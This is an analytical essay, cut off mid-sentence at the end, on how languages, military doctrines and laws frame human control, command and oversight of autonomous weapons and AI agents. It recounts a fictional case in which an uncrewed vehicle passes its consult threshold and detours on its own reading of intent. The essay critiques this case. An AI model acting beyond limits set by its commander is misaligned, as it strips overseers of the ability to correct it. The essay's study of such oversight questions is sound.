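# How cultures and political traditions understand command and human control over autonomous systems

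## Command, control and oversight: the terms and how languages divide them

An autonomous system is a machine that, once started, chooses some of its actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a driverless car, a missile that picks out a ship with its own radar, and a software agent that answers its owner's mail overnight. Almost every government that has taken a position on autonomous systems, especially armed ones, holds that people must keep control of them. Diplomats have argued since 2014 over what that means for weapons, mainly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on arms that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI in civilian life.

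There is less agreement about human control than there appears to be. The usual word for "control" suggests steering in some languages and inspection in others. Armies disagree about how much a commander should leave to subordinates, and ethical traditions disagree about what a loyal subordinate should do when given a bad order. Some of these differences should matter to an engineer or a judge, while others are probably only differences of phrasing. We need fixed definitions to tell them apart.

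### The basic terms

Engineers often distinguish autonomy from automation. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, reserve "automation" for machines that follow fixed rules to predictable results, and "autonomy" for AI-driven systems that work without human intervention in a given setting. The definition above is wider because it depends only on whether a person approves each action. That suits the weapons debate, since at least one government told the UN Secretary-General that an autonomous weapon need not contain any AI (*Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2024, A/79/88).

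An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition closely follows the working definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross, from which some states took theirs. Human Rights Watch (2012) had described "fully autonomous weapons" in much the same way, when some military and robotics experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. States have still not agreed on a definition. Several want to exclude air and missile defence systems, arguing that these are defensive, run on deterministic algorithms and have caused no legal controversy in decades of use.

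*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI and the Red Cross, argues that autonomous weapons are hard to control because their surroundings trigger them. The person who activates one therefore does not know which target it will strike, or exactly when and where.

Command is the authority, recognised by others, to give orders, together with responsibility for the results. Control is the ability to make a system behave as intended by setting limits, watching, correcting or stopping it. It comes in degrees and depends on equipment, information and time. A captain whose rudder has jammed is still in command of the ship but has lost control of it, while a hijacker on the bridge has control without command. Military usage tends to combine the two terms. For example, one of the eleven guiding principles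 that experts from CCW states affirmed in 2019 refers to "a responsible chain of human command and control".

Human oversight is supervision of an AI system by people who can understand it, intervene and stop it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) treat oversight as something people do while a system is running, as distinct from design reviews and audits. They borrow a list of the supervisor's tasks from the engineer Thomas Sheridan: plan the job, teach it to the machine, monitor the machine's work, intervene where necessary, and learn for the next time. Monitoring is the hardest, because attention drifts and watching every step defeats the purpose of automating. An overseer need not hold command; a night-shift technician, for example, may have the power to stop a system whose purpose she did not set and cannot change.

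A common scale describes where a person stands in relation to the machine's loop of sensing, deciding and acting. With a person in the loop, the machine waits for approval before each action. With a person on the loop, it acts unless the supervisor vetoes the action. With people out of the loop, nobody takes part once the system is running. Some recent writers add a human "over" the loop, who sets goals and constraints beforehand. Baum and colleagues develop that idea for AI agents whose steps are too many and too small for anyone to approve one by one.

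The scale is useful but crude. The same drone can navigate with nobody in the loop and still need a person's consent to fire, and its place on the scale can change within seconds if a radio link fails. The scale also doesn't measure the quality of the human contribution, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is formally in the loop.

### "Meaningful human control"

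That last worry produced the phrase that has been central to most of the debate since. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, assured the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control". A Ministry of Defence doctrine note from two years earlier was hard to reconcile with that promise. It described an unmanned aircraft that would search an area for a particular type of target and report what it found to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensor data, without asking anyone, would be "only a small technical step", and would be entirely legal provided that the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war and met the rules of engagement.

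Article 36, a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, replied in April in *Killer Robots* (2013). It pointed out that a human being always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so a promise of "human control" in that sense rules nothing out. It asked the government to commit instead to meaningful human control over individual attacks, and gave three minimum requirements. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the system's reasons for proposing a given object as a target, and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Later writers sometimes credit the phrase "meaningful human control" to philosophers at Delft, whose account of it appeared five years after Article 36's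 paper.

In a background paper for the CCW talks of April 2016, Article 36 reduced the idea of "meaningful human control" to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who merely presses "fire" when a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantive sense. Some human control is therefore necessary, and it must pass a threshold that the word "meaningful" indicates but does not define. The organisation conceded that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would have left the same question open, and it presented the phrase as a way to structure a debate.

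The paper bases its legal argument on the law of war, which addresses people and requires them to make certain judgments about each "attack": whether the target is a military objective, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and whether to call the attack off. An attack can include several strikes, but it must be limited in space and time, or people can no longer make these judgments properly. The organisation Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch those limits until one decision covered a whole operation. It also argued that, in environments of equal complexity, a larger search area or a longer running time makes the outcome less predictable and so reduces control. Because environments differ in complexity, a large area of open sea may still be easier to understand than a small area of town.

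As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks". This left it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, over its critical functions, or over each attack. These demands differ, because a navy can have excellent control over a weapon system, in the sense that the system is well tested and operates within its settings, and still let it carry out attacks that no person has considered. The United Nations report of 2024 includes the opinion that a focus on meaningful human control is not useful. The general idea nevertheless has broad support. *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to Resolution 78/241* (2024), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counted 36 submissions in favour of some standard of human control, out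 of 58 from states, groups of states and international organisations.

Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, thinks the word "meaningful" has done damage. For some who want a total ban, he writes, meaningful control requires a hand on the trigger, while others would count an engineer who wrote part of the targeting code years earlier. He also considers the standard passive, because an operator can have a kill switch and never think about it. He proposes "mindful" control, which requires the user to be attentive and to deliberate. This addresses the standard's passivity better than its vagueness. It also does little for a weapon out of radio contact, because an attentive user can still have nothing to act on.

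### Tracking and tracing

The fullest attempt to replace the adjective "meaningful" with conditions comes from philosophy, in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of when a person is responsible for an ordinary action. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, and it must be the person's own. An agoraphobe who sees someone in need outside the window may recognise the reason to help but stay indoors because of the phobia, so her behaviour does not respond to that reason. A victim of brainwashing does respond to reasons, but they are someone else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven then extend the "process" to include machines. When a commander acts through a drone, the drone is part of the process, and both conditions apply to the commander and drone together.

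The first condition becomes tracking: the system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. To make this precise they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the statement that children are present at the target, and M the method, say a camera with recognition software, by which the commander finds out. M tracks P when two conditionals hold:

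- if P were true, M would indicate that children are present;
- if P were false, M would not indicate it.

Both conditionals cover circumstances that may never have arisen, so a good record is not enough to satisfy them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake until researchers noticed that it was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. Tracking also requires that the machine should behave differently if the commander's reasons were different. When children are present, for example, it should hold the attack as well as label them correctly. The two philosophers allow that designers will have to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose rather than require perfection.

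The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her to account for those effects. The model is the drunk driver, who could not control the car at the moment of the crash but whose responsibility traces back to the decision to drink, which he or she could control. An organisation can easily fail this test. Its programmers may know exactly how limited a weapon is but assume that its use is the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility for its use but overestimates the weapon for lack of training. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that nobody has meaningful control in this case, because no single person has both the knowledge and the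 responsibility.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account falls between two earlier positions. Peter Asaro held that a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda argued that a commander who follows NATO's targeting procedures keeps sufficient control even if no one is involved when the weapon engages. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that existing procedures deliver it, since a rule requiring generals to know the relevant facts does not mean that they know them. Before launching, a general would have to weigh the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the need for closer supervision, the chances of deactivating it in time, its resistance to hacking and the training of its operators.

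Two features of the theory matter for comparing cultures. First, a system can satisfy it while doing wrong. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under control and the commander is guilty. Second, the definition of tracking does not specify whose reasons count. They might be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's, so people who accept the definition but hold different norms can disagree about whether a given machine satisfies it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge this but do not link it to national or religious traditions. That link is an inference, though a natural one, since traditions of command and loyalty are largely answers to the question of whose reasons a subordinate should serve.

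### "Human control" in French, Russian and Chinese

The UN issued report A/79/88 in its official languages, so readers can compare an English phrase with its equivalents in other languages. The table compares the report's summary of governments' views in French (*Systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes*, 2024), Russian (*Смертоносные автономные системы вооружений*, 2024) and Chinese (*致命自主武器系统*, 2024), with literal meanings in brackets where they differ from the English.

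| English | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| human control | contrôle humain | kontrol so storony cheloveka (control on the part of a human) | ren de kongzhi |
| meaningful human control | contrôle humain véritable (genuine) | znachimyi kontrol so storony cheloveka (significant) | ren shiji kongzhi (actual) |
| nominal human input | intervention humaine minimale (minimal intervention) | nominalnoe uchastie cheloveka (nominal participation) | mingyi rengong touru |

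The Russian choice has attracted the most comment, because Russian has two candidates for "control". *Kontrol* tends to mean checking. A *kontrolyor* is a ticket inspector, and a factory's quality department carries out *kontrol*. *Upravlenie* is used for driving a car, running a firm or directing troops, and Soviet theorists built a science on it. In the Russian edition of the United Nations report, "human control" is *kontrol* throughout the summary, but where South Korea's reply mentions a responsible human chain of command and control, "command and control" is *komandovanie i upravlenie*. The Russian wording separates two meanings that a reader of the English could take for one.

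Russia's reply to the Secretary-General, written in Russian, distinguishes *kontrol* from *upravlenie*. Russia accepts human *kontrol* over the functioning of autonomous weapons as an important limit, and adds that states need not ensure it solely through direct *upravlenie*. The ways it lists to exercise *kontrol* include restrictions on targets, duration and area; timely intervention and deactivation; tests in realistic conditions; inspection of the manufacturing process; and supervision of how parts are scrapped. Factory inspection is an ordinary form of *kontrol*, though it looks odd in English as a form of human control over a weapon.

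This supports only limited conclusions. The same reply requires that a human operator or a higher-level control system be able to step into the weapon's control loop and change its mode or shut it down, which goes well beyond inspection. One item on the list concerns access to "*upravlenie (kontrol)*", with the second word in brackets as though it explained the first. Russian officials can evidently say whatever an English speaker can say about control, and they sometimes treat the two words as close in meaning.

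In the English text of the United Nations report, one element of human control is that people retain the ability to exercise their judgment as far as the law of war requires. The French and Chinese versions also refer to judgment, but in the Russian version a person retains *kontrol* over decision-making. Someone who exercises judgment makes the decision, whereas someone who has *kontrol* over decision-making may only be checking decisions that a machine has made. The Russian version uses *suzhdenie* for human judgment two paragraphs earlier, so the change is probably a drafting accident. The summary of a report is not binding, but the same accident in a treaty would give lawyers grounds to dispute its meaning.

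Chinese separates command from control about as clearly as English does. *Kongzhi* means controlling a machine, a process or an epidemic, and *zhihui* means commanding troops or conducting an orchestra. The Chinese edition from the United Nations uses *ren de kongzhi* for human control and *zhihui zeren* for command responsibility, the principle that commanders answer for the use of force under their command. For oversight, it uses *jiandu*, the ordinary word for supervision, including the supervision of officials.

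*Shiji*, used to translate "meaningful", means "actual". Actual control exists in practice and not only on paper, while "meaningful" also concerns the quality of that control. On a plain reading, an operator who has a working stop button but doesn't know what the weapon is detecting has actual control, but would fail Article 36's test because they lack information. The French *véritable* falls somewhere between "actual" and "meaningful".

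French has its own version of the Russian ambiguity in the single word *contrôle*. It comes from *contre-rôle*, a duplicate register for checking the original, and it still means checking when used for passport control and tax audits. Under English influence it has also come to mean mastery of a situation, and readers often have to rely on the preposition to tell which sense is meant. The French text of General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military AI refers to "un jugement et un contrôle humains sur l'emploi de la force", where *sur* ("over") suggests mastery.

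These language differences could affect legal obligations if "without human control" became the test of legality. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has pressed for that test, most recently in a 2025 message, the United Nations' *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*, which asked for a binding instrument by 2026. The CCW has six equally authentic language versions, and a protocol to it would presumably have them too. A state could then argue from the Russian text that thorough testing and preset limits amount to *kontrol*, so the ban does not cover its weapon. However, the general law of treaties presumes that a term means the same in every authentic text, and requires interpreters to reconcile real differences in the light of the treaty's purpose. The state could also make much the same argument in English, where governments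 already count limits on area and duration among the elements of control. Translation therefore gives states more ways to interpret a term that was already open to many interpretations. In every language, the remedy is to write down what the human being must know and be able to do.

### "Human oversight" in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human supervision of high-risk systems, is titled "Human oversight" in English, "Menschliche Aufsicht" in German, "Supervisión humana" in Spanish and "Contrôle humain" in French.

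The English, German and Spanish words for oversight agree fairly closely. In each, someone responsible watches while another does the work. *Aufsicht* perhaps has the strongest legal associations, since German uses it for regulators and for a parent's duty to supervise a child, and a parent who neglects that duty can be liable for damage the child causes. French, by contrast, uses *contrôle humain* both in the AI Act, where the English has "oversight", and in UN documents on weapons, where the English has "control". English-speaking lawyers can argue from the different words, for instance, that control requires the power to direct a system and oversight only the power to watch and halt it. In French that argument needs another basis, because both standards have the same name.

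The practical effect is probably modest. All language versions of an EU law have equal standing, and the Court of Justice interprets them by comparing them and considering the purpose of the rule. The body of Article 14 also specifies what the people in charge must be able to do, so the wording of the title matters less. The difference is more likely to matter outside court. A compliance officer in Lyon who has read only the title could reasonably set up routine checks of the system's outputs, while a colleague in Munich could appoint somebody to watch it run.

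These comparisons show which meaning comes to mind first in a language, but little about what its speakers are able to think. The UN report's six elements of human control include limits on targets, limits on time and place, and the power to interrupt or deactivate the system, and every version examined here includes these three. Speakers of the same language also disagree, as do the two English-speaking camps Holland Michel describes, one that wants a human hand on the trigger and one that is content with an engineer's code.

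### What "culture" covers

"Culture" can refer to at least four things that can shape how people understand control: philosophical and religious tradition, military doctrine, political institutions, and public attitudes. These can conflict within a single country. In 2013, a British minister promised permanent human control, while the same ministry had a doctrine note under which an unsupervised attack could be lawful. Neither position alone represented "the British view".

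Ideas also spread from one culture to another. Liu and Xu, who work at universities in Hefei and Hangzhou, base their account of human control largely on Fischer and Ravizza and on the philosophers at Delft, and recommend meaningful human control as a global standard. The Confucian classics would have been a poor basis for predicting their position. Showing that a tradition influences how a state designs or regulates machines requires evidence of how that influence occurred, such as a manual that cites the tradition, a training course, a survey or a negotiator's speech. A resemblance between an old text and a new policy is only a reason to look for such evidence.

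### A drone without a radio link

One case illustrates all these terms. A commander orders an armed drone to search a specific area for a specific type of enemy vehicle. After launch, the radio link fails. The drone then finds a vehicle that matches the description, with several people beside it whom the order did not mention. They could be the crew, mechanics, or a family asking for directions. The British doctrine note of 2011 describes a similar case, but there the drone is meant to operate without a supervisor.

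When a drone loses its link, no person decides at that moment what it does next. An engineer who wrote the default, or an officer who selected it before take-off, has already chosen whether it returns, circles or carries on with the attack. The definitions are somewhat hard to apply to this case. If the drone can attack only on a human signal, it is not an autonomous weapon in the Red Cross's sense, and without the link it cannot attack. If it can proceed alone, it is one. Russia's proposed definition might still exclude it, because that definition covers only fully autonomous uncrewed systems designed to carry out their tasks without any operator involvement, and this drone was supposed to have an operator.

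It is harder to say what counts as control. Boulanin and colleagues sort control measures into limits on how the weapon may be used, measures that shape the environment, such as keeping civilians out of the area, and arrangements that let a person supervise and intervene. The broken link removes only the last of these. A twenty-minute search of empty desert may still be under tolerable control, but a six-hour search of a market town is not. A Russian officer could add that *upravlenie*, as live direction, has ceased, but *kontrol*, as tests and preset limits, continues.

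The tracking condition requires that the drone would behave differently if the people were not there, which a clock and a map cannot ensure. Software that recognises vehicles but has no category for bystanders fails this condition, however accurate its recognition. A human scout in the same position would probably hesitate without being told to. Baum and colleagues point out that human subordinates absorb a superior's wider purposes through training and conversation, while for an AI agent somebody has to spell these purposes out in advance. Their example is an office assistant, but the same reasoning applies to the drone, because its order does not mention people and it has no upbringing to make up for the omission.

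Russia's reply to the UN places responsibility for the result on the official who set the task and gave the order. Article 36 would begin the inquiry with the commander and extend it to those who built the weapon and supplied the information. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that responsibility depends on what people understood beforehand. They argue that a commander who understood that the software could not detect bystanders, and launched anyway, is responsible for the deaths. If only the programmers understood this, and they thought it was the commander's concern, the deaths may not be traceable to anyone.

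## Command by stated intent in the Prussian and NATO tradition

Long before they had drones, armies had to manage subordinates who were out of contact. Most NATO armies now say they handle this through mission command, in which a superior states what to achieve and why, and lets subordinates decide how. The German name is *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission-type tactics".

The superior states the purpose of the operation and the result wanted, sets limits on such things as time, area and risk, and assigns troops and supplies. The subordinate explains the task back to catch misunderstandings early, then makes a plan. If the situation changes, the subordinate may change the plan, and may even depart from the letter of an order that no longer serves its purpose. Suppose a brigade tells a company to seize a bridge by dawn so that the brigade can cross the river. The company finds the bridge in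 ruins and an undefended ford a mile upstream. Knowing the purpose of the order allows the captain to take the ford without waiting for new orders and report it when the radio allows.

Under detailed command, the superior also prescribes the route, timing and method, and a subordinate who meets something unexpected reports it and waits. This is not simply the bad version of mission command. It makes sense when aircraft and artillery share the same airspace, or when a single mistake would be catastrophic, as with nuclear weapons. But it depends on working communications and on a headquarters that knows more than the people on the spot. (Soviet theorists started from a different idea, command as a feedback loop.)

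### From Prussia to NATO

Historians often trace this tradition to Prussia's defeat by Napoleon in 1806, which Prussian reformers blamed partly on officers who waited for orders. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, turned that lesson into a method of command. His armies were too large and too spread out for one man to direct, and he expected any plan to break down soon after the first serious fighting. He therefore wanted orders to contain only what subordinates could not decide for themselves. Officers still repeat a story, possibly apocryphal, in which a major defends a blunder by saying he obeyed orders, and a Prussian prince replies that the king made him a major because he should know when not to obey.

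The German field manual of 1933 also treated inaction as a worse fault than choosing the wrong means, a preference that becomes important with machines. Officers could accept this rule because years of shared schooling and war games had taught them to draw similar conclusions from the same facts.

The American and British armies took up the idea in the 1980s, when they expected to face a larger Soviet force that would jam their radios. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) compares its current versions in the doctrines of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. All five include the commander's intent, a short statement of purpose and desired result. Only the American, Australian and Canadian doctrines also list "disciplined initiative" and the acceptance of risk, and New Zealand's does not list mutual trust. Australian doctrine describes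 initiative as a duty. It also defines control as a limited authority over part of what other units do, which differs from control over a machine.

These armies may not practise mission command as their doctrine describes it. Sjøgren and Nilsson, quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, found considerable differences in how Western militaries implement it. Eitan Shamir's *Transforming Command* (2011), a study of the American, British and Israeli armies, described a persistent gap between their doctrine and their habits. Critics blame peacetime careers, in which an officer gains little from a bold decision and can lose a great deal from a bad one. Defenders can reply that some tight supervision is deliberate, since one wrongly bombed house may undo months of work in a counterinsurgency. Published doctrine is weak evidence of practice, and Chinese officers write about mission command too. The gap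 between doctrine and practice weakens a common argument for extending mission command to machines, which is that Western armies already know how to command this way.

### Two proposals for "meaningful human command"

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the Australian researcher Kate Devitt proposed an early version of command by stated intent for autonomous weapons. She began with cases in which a person cannot deliberate properly while the system is running. A system that fires at incoming missiles acts too fast for anyone to follow. An underwater surveillance vehicle may do nothing of interest for weeks, so its supervisor's attention drifts. A swarm makes too many decisions at once.

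Devitt proposes deliberating beforehand and recording the result in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. The people who will be accountable for a weapon first work with it in trials, exercises and simulations. The simulations slow down fast events and speed up slow ones so that a person can judge each decision. Before deployment, those people authorise what the system may do in which circumstances. Devitt offers this as a method and leaves the legal limits for each weapon to be worked out case by case.

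Critics of living wills have long objected that people predict their future circumstances and wishes badly, and the same objection applies to instructions given to a weapon in advance. Hospitals partly make up for this by consulting a relative who knows the patient, but nobody can clarify the instructions for a drone without a radio link. Unlike a living will, which concerns the patient's own body, a weapon's instructions also mostly affect people who never agreed to them.

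Hepworth and colleagues borrow Devitt's phrase "meaningful human command" but tie it to mission command. They want the phrase to replace "meaningful human control", which they understand as supervision by an operator who can step in. An enemy can jam the link that such supervision needs, and waiting for a person loses the speed that armies want from autonomy. They would have a commander state an intent and the machine carry it out in its own way within set bounds. The disagreement is partly about words, because most accounts, including the joint study by SIPRI and the Red Cross, treat limits set in advance as a form of control. On those accounts, a machine that stays within tested bounds is still under control.

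In the main illustration, which is fictional, a soldier lies unconscious after an attack, and air defences keep helicopters away, so the commander assigns the evacuation to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander chooses a partly covered one, ranks concealment above speed, and asks for notice and a recommendation if any detour adds more than 5% to the journey. Dust slows the vehicle, which adds 2–3%, and it carries on. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

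Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as what a good human subordinate would have done, and it probably is. But the vehicle went past the point where it was supposed to consult, based on its own interpretation of a larger purpose. The decision looks right because the extra delay was small, a life was at stake and the detour harmed nobody. An armed machine that reasoned the same way would relax its limits when nobody could correct it.

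### Stating and understanding intent

The case for commanding machines by intent holds only if the commander can put the intent into words, the machine understands it and has proved trustworthy, and the commander remains responsible.

Commanders usually state their intent to people who can fill in what the order leaves out. A lieutenant told to "keep the road open" knows not to shell an ambulance that has broken down on it. Most human subordinates would also treat a 5% allowance for delay as flexible and a ban on firing near a school as absolute, even if both appeared in the same list. For a machine, someone has to specify which limits are flexible. If the commander must do this for every limit, the order grows until it resembles detailed command, with the details given before launch.

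In 2020, Robert Bunker assessed for the Association of the United States Army whether the principles of mission command apply between people and machines. He answered "no" for mutual trust, "yes" for accepting risk, and "yes and no" for shared understanding, intent, orders and initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four "yes and no" answers to "yes", with qualifications such as "functionally bounded". This change is premature because their evidence is the evacuation story, which they wrote themselves and in which the vehicle succeeds. They also observe that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and that there is no agreed definition of it for the machine's side.

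*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), by a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, argues that machines compute but do not judge. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and social cues to tell which. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open sea, but argues that more data will not solve the problem in close ground combat. That last claim is a prediction about machines, and such predictions have a poor record. Ramos's own experience also complicates the argument, because it is a case of human judgment failing. In Afghanistan in 2009, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. Ramos authorised fire, it went to the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

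Testers should be able to check a machine's understanding by giving it the same task for two different purposes, putting it in situations where the purposes call for different actions, and seeing whether its behaviour changes. This test follows from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, and it doesn't require settling what machines "really" grasp. It is stricter than having the machine repeat the mission back, as the evacuation vehicle does, which proves little because a system can restate an order that it will misapply.

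### Earning trust

In mission command, the commander trusts the subordinate to act sensibly, and the subordinate trusts the commander to back them after an honest mistake. Hepworth and colleagues concede that a machine cannot return trust, and they settle for "functional confidence", which a commander gains through testing and experience. The loss of mutual trust may matter less than it seems, because officers need their superior's backing to keep fear of blame from making them timid, and a machine has no such fear. But fear of blame also restrains people, and a machine would lack that restraint.

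Confidence in a machine must still come from evidence, and the American evidence is mixed. The US Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the 10 had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach those principles had filled three of its 10 posts. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. Even so, a commander who cannot learn how a system behaves after deployment has little basis for growing to trust it the way they would a new lieutenant.

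A system that passes every trial may still fail against an enemy who has studied how to deceive it. A software update can also change the system's behaviour, in which case part of the earlier test record no longer applies.

### Responsibility, and the word "commander"

After the shooting in Afghanistan, Ramos immediately told a superior officer that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. A machine can't meaningfully take responsibility, which is the most common objection to treating it as a subordinate. When a human lieutenant misreads the commander's intent, the two can share the blame. When a machine misreads it, either the commander takes the machine's share of the blame too or nobody does.

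Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always leads up to deployment, so the gap in responsibility is an illusion. This answers people who think no human was involved, but it does not help when the humans involved could not have foreseen the result. Devitt treats reasonable foresight as a condition of moral responsibility, along with knowledge and the freedom to decide. Yet Hepworth and colleagues say that their approach does not try to predict what the machine will do, and that doing so may sometimes be impossible. The two positions are compatible only if the limits are tight enough for a commander to foresee the range of outcomes and accept all of it. Hepworth and colleagues also want to hold the unit as a whole partly accountable, which could make it harder to say who should have set tighter limits.

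The law adds a more technical difficulty. In international criminal law, "command responsibility" is a superior's liability for crimes committed by subordinates. Under Article 28 of the Statute of the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable if three things hold:

- forces under their effective command and control committed the crimes, as a result of their failure to control those forces properly;
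- they knew of the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known;
- they failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them, or to refer the matter to the authorities.

A machine does not commit crimes, since a crime requires a guilty mind. In law, someone who launches an autonomous weapon is therefore an attacker using a weapon. A prosecutor would normally have to prove that person's own intent or knowledge, which is usually harder than proving that a superior should have known what the troops were doing. Calling the user a "commander" may therefore suggest a form of accountability that the law does not provide. It could also help a defendant present an unlawful attack as mere poor supervision. Devitt uses "command responsibility" more broadly, for the moral and legal conditions that the responsible human must meet, and readers could easily confuse the two senses.

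The word "commander" can also be stretched to cover machines. Hepworth and colleagues imagine machines that divide a task and delegate the parts to other machines, and they suggest giving robots the equivalent of a rank, though they say this isn't meant to humanise them. But who commands sometimes has legal consequences. The law of the sea, for instance, defines a warship partly by the commissioned officer who commands it. Armies would do better to keep "commander" for a person with recognised authority, and to call the soldier who sends out a drone its user or operator.

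### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States uses a different standard from meaningful human control. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires autonomous weapons to be designed to let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

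American diplomats explained in a 2018 paper for the CCW talks that "appropriate" is flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon, the setting and the function. They wrote that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. The phrase fits mission command well, since a commander exercises judgment by setting the purpose and limits and choosing a suitable weapon, and need not approve each shot. The directive does not require a person in the loop, although it is commonly believed to. Its weakness is that "appropriate" sets no minimum, so two officials could apply it in good faith and reach opposite decisions about the same weapon.

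On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear from public reporting whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. In a letter of 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hasty revision could increase the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked what would protect troops and civilians if the update curtailed commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment.

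The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but it does not repeat the phrase about human judgment. It defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which leaves no obvious place for a robot to hold a rank. Respect for the chain of command is a weaker requirement than judgment, because a weapon can meet it by instantly carrying out a badly considered order.

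NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. In it, the Pentagon foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which AI does so under human monitoring, and says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about this, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, which is stricter than the directive. The official's statement and the doctrine may both be accurate, because the statement describes present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future.

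People also disagree about whose intent a military AI should follow. The Associated Press' *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. In mission command terms, a supplier's restrictions are limits that the commander did not set. They may be good limits, but the commander needs to know about them before relying on the machine.

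### When headquarters can see everything

AI could also weaken mission command among people. Moltke complained that the telegraph let a distant government interfere with a general in the field. In Vietnam, senior American officers circled over firefights in helicopters and instructed company commanders. In 2009 the analyst Peter Singer wrote about "tactical generals", including one who watched a live drone feed, ordered a strike on a compound and chose the size of the bomb.

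Generals used to be unable to direct every unit in detail, since nobody can watch a thousand feeds. AI may remove that limit by summarising the feeds and turning a general's wishes into detailed orders for every drone. Hepworth and colleagues instead expect the growing volume of information to push armies to decentralise. The technology allows either, and the outcome will depend on who has permission to act. The Pentagon plans to have the US Autonomous Warfare Command running in an initial form by October 2027. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a single four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts, but its approved mission is mostly about building and sustaining drones, so it does not yet settle whether control will be centralised.

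If senior leaders take over small decisions, junior officers will get less practice in making them. An army could then give its machines far more discretion than its captains, and would discover the captains' lack of practice when communications failed and they had to decide for themselves.

### The drone without a link

In the test case, a drone that has lost its radio link finds the type of vehicle it was sent to look for, but several people are beside it and the order did not mention them. Under mission command, the order was already defective because it gave no purpose. Suppose the commander had said the purpose was to stop enemy rocket launchers from firing on a nearby town, without harming civilians. A human pilot with a dead radio could use that purpose to decide what to do. The pilot might circle to see whether the people were loading rockets or asking for directions, or follow the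 vehicle until it was alone.

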